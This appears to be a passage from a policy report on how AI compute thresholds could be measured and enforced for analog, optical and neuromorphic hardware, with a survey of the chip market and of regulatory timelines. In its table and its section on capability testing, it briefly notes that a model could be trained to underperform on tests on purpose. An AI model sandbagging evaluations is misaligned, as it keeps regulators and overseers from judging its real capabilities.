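A regulator who doubts that FLOP can cover non-digital hardware could revise the unit or replace it. Any revised or new measure should pass four tests. A developer should be able to estimate it before training, because some duties begin then. An outsider should be able to verify it afterwards. It should apply to any type of hardware. And lowering the measured value should carry some disadvantage for the developer, such as a weaker model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, which ranks eleven possible metrics, uses versions of all these tests except the one about hardware.

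| Measure | Estimate before training | Verify afterwards | Any substrate | Costly to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-equivalent operations | Yes | Yes, with good records | Only with an agreed digital algorithm | Mostly |
| Information processed | Upper limit only | Yes, with noise measurements | In principle | No, as fewer bits lower the total |
| Energy or cost | Roughly | Yes, from meters and invoices | Yes | No, as efficient hardware lowers the total |
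| Hardware benchmarks | Yes | Yes | If the device can run the task | Partly |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with expertise | Yes | No, as a model can underperform on purpose |
| Developer's size or spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Partly |

### Digital-equivalent operations

The smallest change is to keep the unit and write the equivalent count into law. Developers of ordinary networks would use the 6·P·D rule, which gives the same result whether transistors, currents or light compute the products, and regardless of how many readings an array needs for each sum.

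This measure passes the first test easily, since developers choose the numbers of parameters and tokens in advance. It is also hard to game, because using fewer of either usually makes the model worse. Verifying it is harder, because an inspector can count the cells in an array but must rely on the developer's records for the number of tokens.

Cloud companies could provide a cross-check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate each customer's total compute, which sets an upper bound on any single workload even if nobody knows what the customer ran. Suppose a customer rents 500 analog chips for 100 days, each capable of 2,000 trillion digital-equivalent operations per second:

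500 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴

The customer can't have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ on those chips alone.

The method fails when the hardware runs an algorithm with no agreed digital counterpart, as in an oscillator network. A regulator could count the operations that the most efficient known digital algorithm would need to get the same result. But the discovery of a better algorithm would then lower the count for a machine that had not changed, and a model might no longer be covered by the law. A fixed simulation rule, such as 100 time steps per oscillation, would give repeatable counts, but the number of steps would be arbitrary. Without a scaling law for oscillators, nobody could say how capable a model with 10²⁵ such operations would be.

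### Information processed

Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, would replace operations with information. They treat a computation as a communication channel and measure how much its output reveals about its input. Their starting point is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

An 8-bit number whose 256 values are all equally likely has an entropy of 8 bits. The work a computation does is the mutual information between its inputs X and outputs Y:

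I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the inputs that remains once the output is known. For example, multiplying two random 1-bit numbers gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The output has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is also the mutual information between the inputs and the output if there is no noise.

Because the result depends on the data, Hawkins and Vuduc rate hardware by its capacity, the highest mutual information that any mix of inputs can produce:

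C = max I(X;Y)

In the 1-bit example, the capacity is 1 bit, which the multiplier reaches if each input is 1 about 71% of the time. Multiplying capacity by the number of computations per second gives a speed in bits per second. For everyday use, they propose an approximation:

I_max ≈ min(total input bits, total output bits)

Two 8-bit inputs contain 16 bits. TPP, the US chip rating, also gives 16 for an 8-bit MAC, because it multiplies two operations by a bit length of 8. TPP is therefore close to the information measure, except that the number of output bits doesn't cap it. If the chip stored the product in only 8 bits, the information measure would fall to 8 and TPP would stay at 16. This difference matters for analog hardware because its outputs are often less precise than its inputs.

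Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise shows the size of the effect:

C = ½ · log₂(1 + S/N)

Here S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A ratio of 30 decibels means the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise, so the channel carries ½ · log₂(1,001), or about 5 bits. An analog result sold as 8-bit would count as only 5 bits at that ratio, and would need about 48 decibels to count as 8. If officials put 5 instead of 8 into the TPP formula, the hypothetical analog data-centre chip rated at 16,000 would drop to 10,000, still about twice the export limit of 4,800.

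This example goes beyond the paper. Hawkins and Vuduc expect noise to lower a machine's score, but they develop only the deterministic digital case and leave extensions to later work.

Analog arrays would make that extension difficult, because the score depends on what counts as one computation. A 512-by-512 array with 8-bit inputs performs 262,144 MACs per pass, which total 4.2 million bits if each counts as 16 bits. But the array outputs only 512 sums, not the individual products. At 8 bits each, those sums carry at most 4,096 bits, about a thousandth as many. Microsoft's optical loop raises the same problem, because if only the final answer counted, thousands of round trips would score no higher than one.

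Bits are also a poor measure for training thresholds. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the information count, but the fit from Kumar and colleagues suggests that each operation would lose only about 16% of its value. A threshold measured in bits would reward developers for a change they already want to make. Mutual information looks more promising for rating chips, where regulators already multiply speed by bit length.

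### Energy, cost and time

Every substrate uses electricity, and an auditor can read a meter without knowing how the machine works. But an energy threshold would treat the same training run very differently on different hardware. By the earlier estimates, a limit of 50 GWh would allow:

- about 5 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s at 16 bits
- about 5 × 10²⁶ on Rubin at 8 bits
- about 5 × 10²⁷ on analog hardware ten times as efficient as Rubin

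The rule would apply first to the developer with the oldest chips, and the one with the best hardware could train with 100 times as many operations before reaching the limit. A limit on training time would have a similar flaw, and a developer could also stay below it by using more machines at once.

The energy total also depends on which equipment the auditor includes. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compared SpiNNaker2, a digital brain-inspired chip, with an ordinary processor and a GPU. The chip used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules for the simulations, orders of magnitude less than the other machines. But getting data in and out took one to two orders of magnitude more energy than on the other machines, which reduced the chip's overall advantage.

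Cost has the same weakness as energy, though to a lesser degree, since electricity was only 6% of the bill in the earlier H100 example. Its main advantage is that a payment to an outside supplier leaves a record even when nobody can count the operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either would trigger a duty. It points out that a developer can trade one for the other. For example, replacing text written by people with machine-generated text saves money but takes a lot of computing.

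They also write that different devices may use different amounts of power for the same work, "but the compute is unambiguous". Compute is ambiguous for oscillators, which strengthens the case for a second threshold. But a machine built by its own developer is hard to price. Casper and colleagues leave hardware purchases out of development costs, so the accounts would need a rental price, and there may be no rental market to set one.

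### Benchmarks for brain-inspired chips

Regulators could compare devices by how well they perform a standard task. NeuroBench, the shared benchmark for neuromorphic systems, has one track for algorithms and another for complete machines. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* lists the first four algorithm tasks, none of which involves a large language model: learning spoken keywords from a few examples, spotting cars and pedestrians in event-camera video, predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain signals, and forecasting a chaotic series of numbers.

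A good score on these tasks is weak evidence that a device can run a chatbot. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found that results from full applications on such hardware are of limited use for judging other applications. NeuroBench doesn't yet solve the substrate problem, because the first version of its algorithm track assumes digital execution in time steps and doesn't define its measurements for analog or continuous-time systems.

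NeuroBench shows that operations can be counted in spiking networks. It reports a dense count of "synaptic operations", which includes every connection, and an effective count, which leaves out connections that have zero weight or receive no signal.

| Task and network | Effective operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, conventional | 7.85 million MACs per sample | 97.1% correct |
| Keywords, spiking | 73 million additions per sample | 93.5% correct |
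| Finger movement, conventional | 3,836 MACs per prediction | Score of 0.593 |
| Finger movement, spiking | 276 additions per prediction | Score of 0.593 |

The keyword results are for the 100 words the networks learned first, and the finger-movement results are for one of two monkeys. Spiking greatly reduces the arithmetic in one task and increases it in the other. The counts leave out the work of updating each neuron, and the resources this takes depend on the circuit. A legal definition would also have to specify whether to use dense or effective counts, since the dense count for the spiking keyword network is about nine times the effective one.

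These figures are hard to reconcile with Kashif and colleagues' claim that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. *Neuroscience, computing, performance, and benchmarks*, an editorial on simulating the brain, makes the more defensible point that a FLOP is "less meaningful" when a simulation is sparse and event-driven.

Kashif and colleagues rely mainly on the NorthPole test. That test measured inference on a digital chip, so it can't show that a training threshold fails. They estimate that NorthPole needed about 100 times fewer operations than an H100, but the model needs roughly 6 billion operations per token on either chip.

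The headline figure of 73 times more tokens per joule also depends on the test conditions. NorthPole processed 28 requests at a time, while the H100 processed one. At 406 tokens per second, the H100 performed about 2.4 trillion operations per second, a quarter of one percent of its peak speed. The result shows that NorthPole can reply quickly, but the H100 would have produced far more tokens per joule with a larger batch.

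Kashif and colleagues propose two new measures. The first is the energy needed to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Intel's Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs. This measure would help buyers, but a regulator couldn't tell from a low figure whether a system needed more oversight or less.

The second is more useful. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so a log could record

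weight-change ratio = changed weights ÷ total weights

Regulators could track the share of a model's weights that change during a set period. If 2,000 of a million weights changed, the share would be 0.2%. A sudden rise could show that a supposedly finished model was learning again, but not how much it had learned. On analog arrays, weights also drift without the measure detecting it, and an operator who rewrote them to correct the drift could set off a false alarm.

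### A separate model for each architecture

Regulators could maintain a separate performance model for each type of hardware instead of using a common unit. The model for GPUs might include memory bandwidth and the share of peak speed that real workloads achieve. The model for crossbars might include array size, converter speed and effective precision, and the one for oscillators might include the number of couplings and the settling time. Officials could then see that a better converter greatly improves one design but barely affects another.

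Separate forecasting models for each type of hardware would improve forecasts, because trends in GPU speed and memory are a poor guide to chips that keep a whole AI model in their arrays. But legislators would still have no single number to put in a law. Someone would have to decide how many coupled oscillators should be treated the same as 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of mixed machines could argue for whichever category suited them, and nobody would have the data to model a new design when it first appeared. Separate models would work better for updating counting rules than as a legal trigger.

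### Testing the model

The best argument for replacing compute is that tests of a finished model directly measure the capabilities that matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. An oscillator model could meet that definition without anyone counting its operations. The paper also gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, but acknowledges that some dangerous specialised systems might score poorly on general benchmarks.

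Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, although their preliminary ranking gives it a medium correlation with risk and capability tests a medium-to-high one. Compute does better in every practical respect, since it is easier to measure, harder to circumvent and available before a model is developed. Tests can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company can choose tests that suit it or train a model to underperform on them.

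Analog hardware weakens some of these advantages because it makes compute harder to measure and verify, while a written examination works the same way on any machine. But noise also complicates the tests. If a chip has a fast, noisy mode and a slower, more accurate one, as IBM's 64-core chip does, a developer could submit the noisy mode for testing and sell the accurate one. Inspectors would have to test every mode that customers can use and, for a mortal model, the actual device.

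Effective compute combines the two approaches. It expresses a model's performance as the amount of training compute needed to reach it without algorithmic improvements. Regulators could extend this to hardware by giving an oscillator model the same figure as a digital reference model that performs equally well, such as one that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. They would not need to count oscillations, but they could determine the figure only after training, and it would change with the choice of benchmark. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising but currently advise regulators against using it.

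### Looking at the developer

Regulators could instead look at a company's staff, revenue or research spending, which they can check before training, whatever hardware the company uses. The final state laws already use revenue, but only to add duties for developers that have passed a compute threshold. Replacing that threshold with a measure of company size would be much cruder, because the rule would cover a large company with harmless models but miss a small start-up with a very efficient machine.

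*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost, the model and its impact, and recommends choosing the one that fits the purpose of the law. An exemption meant to protect start-ups can reasonably depend on staff numbers, while a rule against misuse should depend on what a model can do. The report describes general developer-level thresholds as undesirable and advises against relying on compute alone. It also warns that the number of users, a measure of impact, becomes known only after release, too late for duties that should apply during training.

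### Compute as a first filter

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that they burden few companies, since only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That advantage would shrink if new hardware made such runs cheap. *Beyond Training* (2026) also supports using compute to identify potentially capable models, but not to govern what happens after training. Developers can stay below a threshold and still get a more capable model by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model or using more compute for inference.

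According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported training compute is accurate, even for GPUs. A better reporting standard would therefore help with every kind of hardware.

Casper and colleagues offer seven principles for such a standard:

1. Count all the cost and compute a developer spends on the way to the final system.
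2. Exclude what went into open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that outsiders can audit.
6. Use independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle would close a gap that analog hardware could widen. Under the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, developers can leave out the compute for a teacher model whose outputs train a smaller one. If the teacher is a mortal model on an analog machine, distillation may be the only way to move its abilities to other hardware. The count would then omit the analog compute, which Casper and colleagues would include.

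The same principle is harder to apply to noise. An array might repeat each multiplication four times and average the results to halve the random error. Casper and colleagues would probably count all four, since they want to include repeated calculations that the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out. A digital-equivalent count would include only one, which seems fairer for a threshold meant to track capability because a digital chip gets the precise answer the first time. The report should still disclose the repeats.

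An itemised report for an analog run could also give the number of array passes, the effective precision and the share of the work done digitally. If it listed the literal and equivalent counts side by side, regulators would see any large difference between them, such as the 33-fold gap in the earlier training example, before it led to a court dispute.

A law could combine these ideas by requiring notification above either 10²⁶ digital-equivalent operations or $100 million in development costs, and basing later duties on capability tests. The crossbar run of 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed the compute threshold. An oscillator developer that spent $130 million would exceed the cost threshold, even if nobody agreed on its operation count. But an equally capable oscillator model that cost $20 million would exceed neither. Regulators could discover its abilities only after training, and only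 if the law let them test models below both thresholds.

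## How fast the hardware arrives and how fast rules are amended

Any of these measures would require amending a law or regulation, and regulators need to start before the hardware reaches the market in large numbers. By early December 2026 the hardware had not yet done so, and most of the companies developing it were building chips to run models, not to train them.

### What was on sale by late 2026

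Mythic, an American company whose chips store weights in flash memory, is one of the few companies offering an analog AI chip. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists the M1 for cameras, drones and similar uses outside data centres. The page also mentions silicon in 30 million vehicles, but that is digital technology from Videantis, a German company whose purchase Mythic (2026) announced in May.

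EnCharge announced its EN100 in May 2025. Eighteen months later, Peddie still treated the chip as "pre-volume" because the company had not disclosed any shipments, price or customers. TetraMem, which uses resistive memory, has tested a 22 nm chip for voice and wearable devices and expected to ship samples in the second half of 2026, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026). *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's next design holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 125 of these chips.

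Q.ANT (2026), a German maker of optical processors, installed hardware at two supercomputing centres and then named the cloud company IONOS as its first commercial customer. A pilot was running at IONOS by late November, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), a Russian press report. Q.ANT says it could accept an order for 100,000 processors but isn't sure its suppliers could keep up. By comparison, Nvidia alone ships millions of data-centre GPUs each year.

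Oscillator and thermodynamic chips are further from the market. Unconventional AI had only simulations to show in June. By October it had made its first test chip and nearly finished a second, according to Nellis's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (2026). Normal Computing sent a chip design to the factory in August 2025 (Normal Computing, 2026). Extropic (2026) describes its hardware as a working prototype and has a letter of intent for up to $75 million from the US Commerce Department. A commercial chip based on Extropic's research "seems years away", according to IO+'s July article *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026).

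Investors are more optimistic. Unconventional AI has raised $475 million, EnCharge over $144 million and Normal Computing over $85 million. Mythic raised $125 million in a December 2025 round, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Mythic Establishes Defense Advisory Board*, and Neurophos, which is developing optical chips, announced a $110 million round. These figures total about $940 million across the five companies.

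### What slows adoption

Analog chips still need digital processors alongside them. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that the company needed a digital processor for the rest. If he meant 95% of the energy, the system would be at most 20 times as efficient even if multiplication used no energy. Mythic claims a 100-fold advantage over GPUs, which would also require the digital part to use no more than a fifth of its present energy.

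The 100-fold claim also depends on the choice of GPU. Microchip's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026) gives 120 TOPS per watt for Mythic's next chips, or about 17 fJ per MAC. This is 85 times the efficiency of an H100 at 16 bits, but only about 12 times that of Rubin at 8 bits and 6 times at 4 bits.

Q.ANT's claims have varied as well. In March, *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) claimed up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload. In May the company reported up to 30 times higher energy efficiency, based on internal tests. By November it reported a four- to fivefold saving, only in simulation, for optical chips working with ordinary processors. These figures measure different things, but the last is the most useful to a data centre because it includes the digital hardware.

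Customers also have to adapt their models. Q.ANT supports code in C++ and Python, but models tuned for GPUs need changes to run efficiently on its chips. EnCharge says its chip looks like any other accelerator to software. Peddie advises developers to test that claim on their own models, since the chip's lower precision can affect accuracy.

Manufacturing adds delays. Normal Computing points out that the first version of a chip often fails and that making another is expensive. Analog memory also has to store weights accurately in nearly every cell. If one cell in a million were faulty, TetraMem's 64-million-weight chip would have about 64 bad cells, which the maker would have to find and work around.

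Some of these products could not easily switch to training. The flash cells that Mythic licensed last for 100,000 write cycles. The earlier example, a training run on 3.3 trillion tokens, had 825,000 weight updates, so cells rewritten at every update would wear out after 12% of the run.

### A moving digital target

Suppose an analog design is ten times as efficient as digital chips when work on it begins, takes five years to reach the market and doesn't improve along the way. Five years is also what Unconventional AI expected to need when it raised its money. If digital efficiency doubles every 2.3 years, the remaining advantage is

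10 ÷ 2^(5/2.3) ≈ 2.2

The doubling time matters a great deal. Nvidia's figures for the H100 from 2022 and Rubin from 2026 give very different results depending on the number format. (The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed.)

| Comparison | Digital gain in four years | Doubling time | What remains of a tenfold lead after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 16 bits | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 6 to 13 years | 5.7 to 7.7 times |
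| Both at 8 bits | 2.7 to 3.4 times | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 2.1 to 2.9 times |
| H100 at 16 bits, Rubin at 4 bits | 11 to 14 times | About 1.1 years | None; digital is 2 to 2.7 times ahead |

The 8-bit row is probably the best guide for analog hardware, which competes at low precision, and it is close to the original assumption. The last row includes a drop from 16 to 4 bits that chipmakers can't repeat.

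A much larger advantage would last longer. If Unconventional AI achieved its goal of a 1,000-fold saving for the whole system, it would still have a 220-fold lead after five years on the 2.3-year assumption.

### Digital rivals

Specialised digital chips compete for the same customers as non-digital ones. Etched (2026) has raised $800 million, nearly as much as the five non-digital companies together, and reports over $1 billion in signed contracts. It had working silicon less than three years after its seed funding, and is valued at $10.3 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). SiMa.ai, another well-funded competitor, targets robots, drones and cars, where Mythic also wants to sell (Dina, 2026, *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*).

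EUCLYD, a Dutch company, makes a programmable inference chip. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the first version uses 4.1 pJ per MAC. That is nearly three times the energy the H100 uses at its best, though EUCLYD used an older 8 nm process. Its planned rack would perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second on 125 kW, or 0.25 pJ per MAC, which is close to Rubin at 8 bits. Because the peak efficiency is similar, EUCLYD's claimed 100-fold advantage per token would have to come mostly from keeping the arithmetic circuits busy.

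Regulators can count operations on all these chips, including hard-wired ones such as those from Taalas. EUCLYD's chip package performs 8,000 trillion operations per second at medium precision and 32,000 trillion at lower precision. If medium and lower precision mean 16 and 4 bits, both figures give a TPP of 128,000, far above the export limit of 4,800.

Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ* gives a date for Q.ANT's commercial systems, and that date can be compared with the other companies' plans.

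| Company | Type | Announced plan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic | Analog | Second chip, the M2, in 2027 | Mythic |
| Q.ANT | Optical | Commercial systems in the second half of 2027 | Astera |
| Unconventional AI | Oscillator | Product around 2030 on its first plan, now ahead of schedule | Nellis |
| Etched | Digital | "Path to gigawatt-scale" in 2027 | Etched |
| EUCLYD | Digital | Early deliveries in 2027 and 2028, full production in 2028 | IO+ |
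| SiMa.ai | Digital | New hardware in 2028 | Dina |

At 2.5 kW per GPU, a gigawatt would power 400,000 Rubins. None of the non-digital companies has announced a plan on that scale.

### What could speed it up

Power shortages are the best reason to expect faster adoption. Naveen Rao, who runs Unconventional AI, says that raising electricity generation by 10–20% would take 20 years (최, 2026, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'*). A company that can't get a larger grid connection could therefore value efficient hardware for far more than the savings on its electricity bill.

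Older manufacturing processes could also help this hardware arrive sooner. Extropic says its chips don't have to wait for scarce factory capacity, and Q.ANT uses a 90 nm process that many factories already run.

AI tools may shorten the design work. Rao says they have put Unconventional AI ahead of its original schedule of three years of research and five years to a product. If such tools cut the five years in the illustration to two and a half, a tenfold lead would shrink only to 4.7-fold. Celera Semiconductor (2026) is also applying AI to analog circuits, but for power management, not AI accelerators.

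Digital designers have the same AI tools. Normal Computing works with more than half of the ten largest chip companies by revenue. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that an AI-designed CPU has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core, although nobody had yet tested the design in silicon. If AI also halved the digital doubling time, the remaining analog lead would return to 2.2-fold.

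A better match between hardware and models could matter more. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip and claims more than 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, along with a scaling law. These models go beyond the small image generators described earlier. But Extropic describes the work as a study of how Z1 "could potentially be used", so someone outside the company needs to test the claim on physical chips.

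### How long amendments take

| Rule | Past change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | First version in October 2022, revision in October 2023 | 12 months |
| US measure of computer speed | CTP in 1991, APP in 2006 | 15 years |
| Wassenaar control list | Agreement in December 2017, US adoption in October 2018 | 10 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021, in force in August 2024 | 39 months |
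| Amendment of the EU AI Act | Proposal in November 2025, in force in July 2026 | 8 months |
| EU counting guidelines | Consultation in April 2025, publication in July 2025 | 3 months |
| California | Veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, signature of SB 53 in September 2025 | 12 months |
| New York | First RAISE Act signed in December 2025, rewritten version in March 2026 | 3 months |

BIS can change export controls without a vote in Congress. It can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency answers public comments. The Wassenaar group reviews its list every year but can change it only if all its members, including Russia, agree.

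Even a year can be too long when a manufacturer only has to adjust an existing product. About a month after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 whose slower links put it outside the controls. BIS closed that gap a year later. A company already producing hybrid analog chips could react just as quickly, for example by moving its digital circuits to a separate chip.

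In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act. Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. With drafting and consultation, the whole process seems likely to take nine months to a year. Rewriting the definition of a floating-point operation would probably need ordinary legislation. Such legislation can pass quickly, as the 2026 amendment did, but lawmakers were then trying to finish before duties took effect that August. Revised guidelines on how to count analog work would be faster and might be enough. The Act, as adopted in 2024, schedules a full review by August 2029.

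California has the most regular schedule, with yearly recommendations starting in January 2027. If the legislature accepted the first set, it could pass a bill by September, and the change would normally take effect in January 2028. New York's three-month rewrite is a poor guide to the speed of future changes, because the governor and legislature had agreed on it before she signed the first version.

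Officials therefore have enough time to make most amendments for an entirely new kind of hardware if they start when a company sends its first design to the factory. EnCharge, for example, had reported no shipments a year and a half after announcing its chip. Officials who wait for large sales will probably be at least eight months late.

### Signs that would give regulators notice

Regulators could agree in advance on events that would start a review. The levels below are suggestions based on the earlier examples.

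| Sign | Level | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained with weight updates on analog hardware | 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, with a loss close to that of GPU training | Shows that the method works beyond small networks |
| An order for hardware that can train | Capacity of 3,000 H100s | Enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation |
| A memory cell in commercial production | Lasts for 25 million write pulses | Could survive the 3.3-trillion-token run with digitally accumulated updates |
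| A scaling law measured on physical chips | Holds over a thousandfold range of training compute | Lets outsiders predict what larger models could do |

The first sign would come well before an analog training run reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training such a model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, 100 million times more than the phase-change experiment with 165,000 connections but 80,000 times fewer than the threshold. If the largest analog training runs then grew tenfold every year, regulators would have nearly five years before one reached it.

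An order for inference chips is less urgent, though it could still matter where the compute used to generate training data counts towards a threshold. Regulators would need to ask whether the arrays can update their weights, because they can't tell that from a buyer's total capacity.

Governments already have ways to see this hardware before it reaches the market. The Commerce Department plans to fund Extropic and includes BIS, so the funding agreement could require measurements that BIS would need to rate the chips. ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned a chip from Signaloid to evaluate it for AI workloads and funds other unconventional accelerators.

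Factory reports would leave out many designs. The US presumption that an advanced chip is controlled applies to TetraMem's 12 nm design but not to its 22 nm chip, Mythic's 28 and 40 nm flash technology or Q.ANT's 90 nm processors. To learn about those, BIS would have to ask the companies directly or extend factory reporting to analog AI chips made with older processes.
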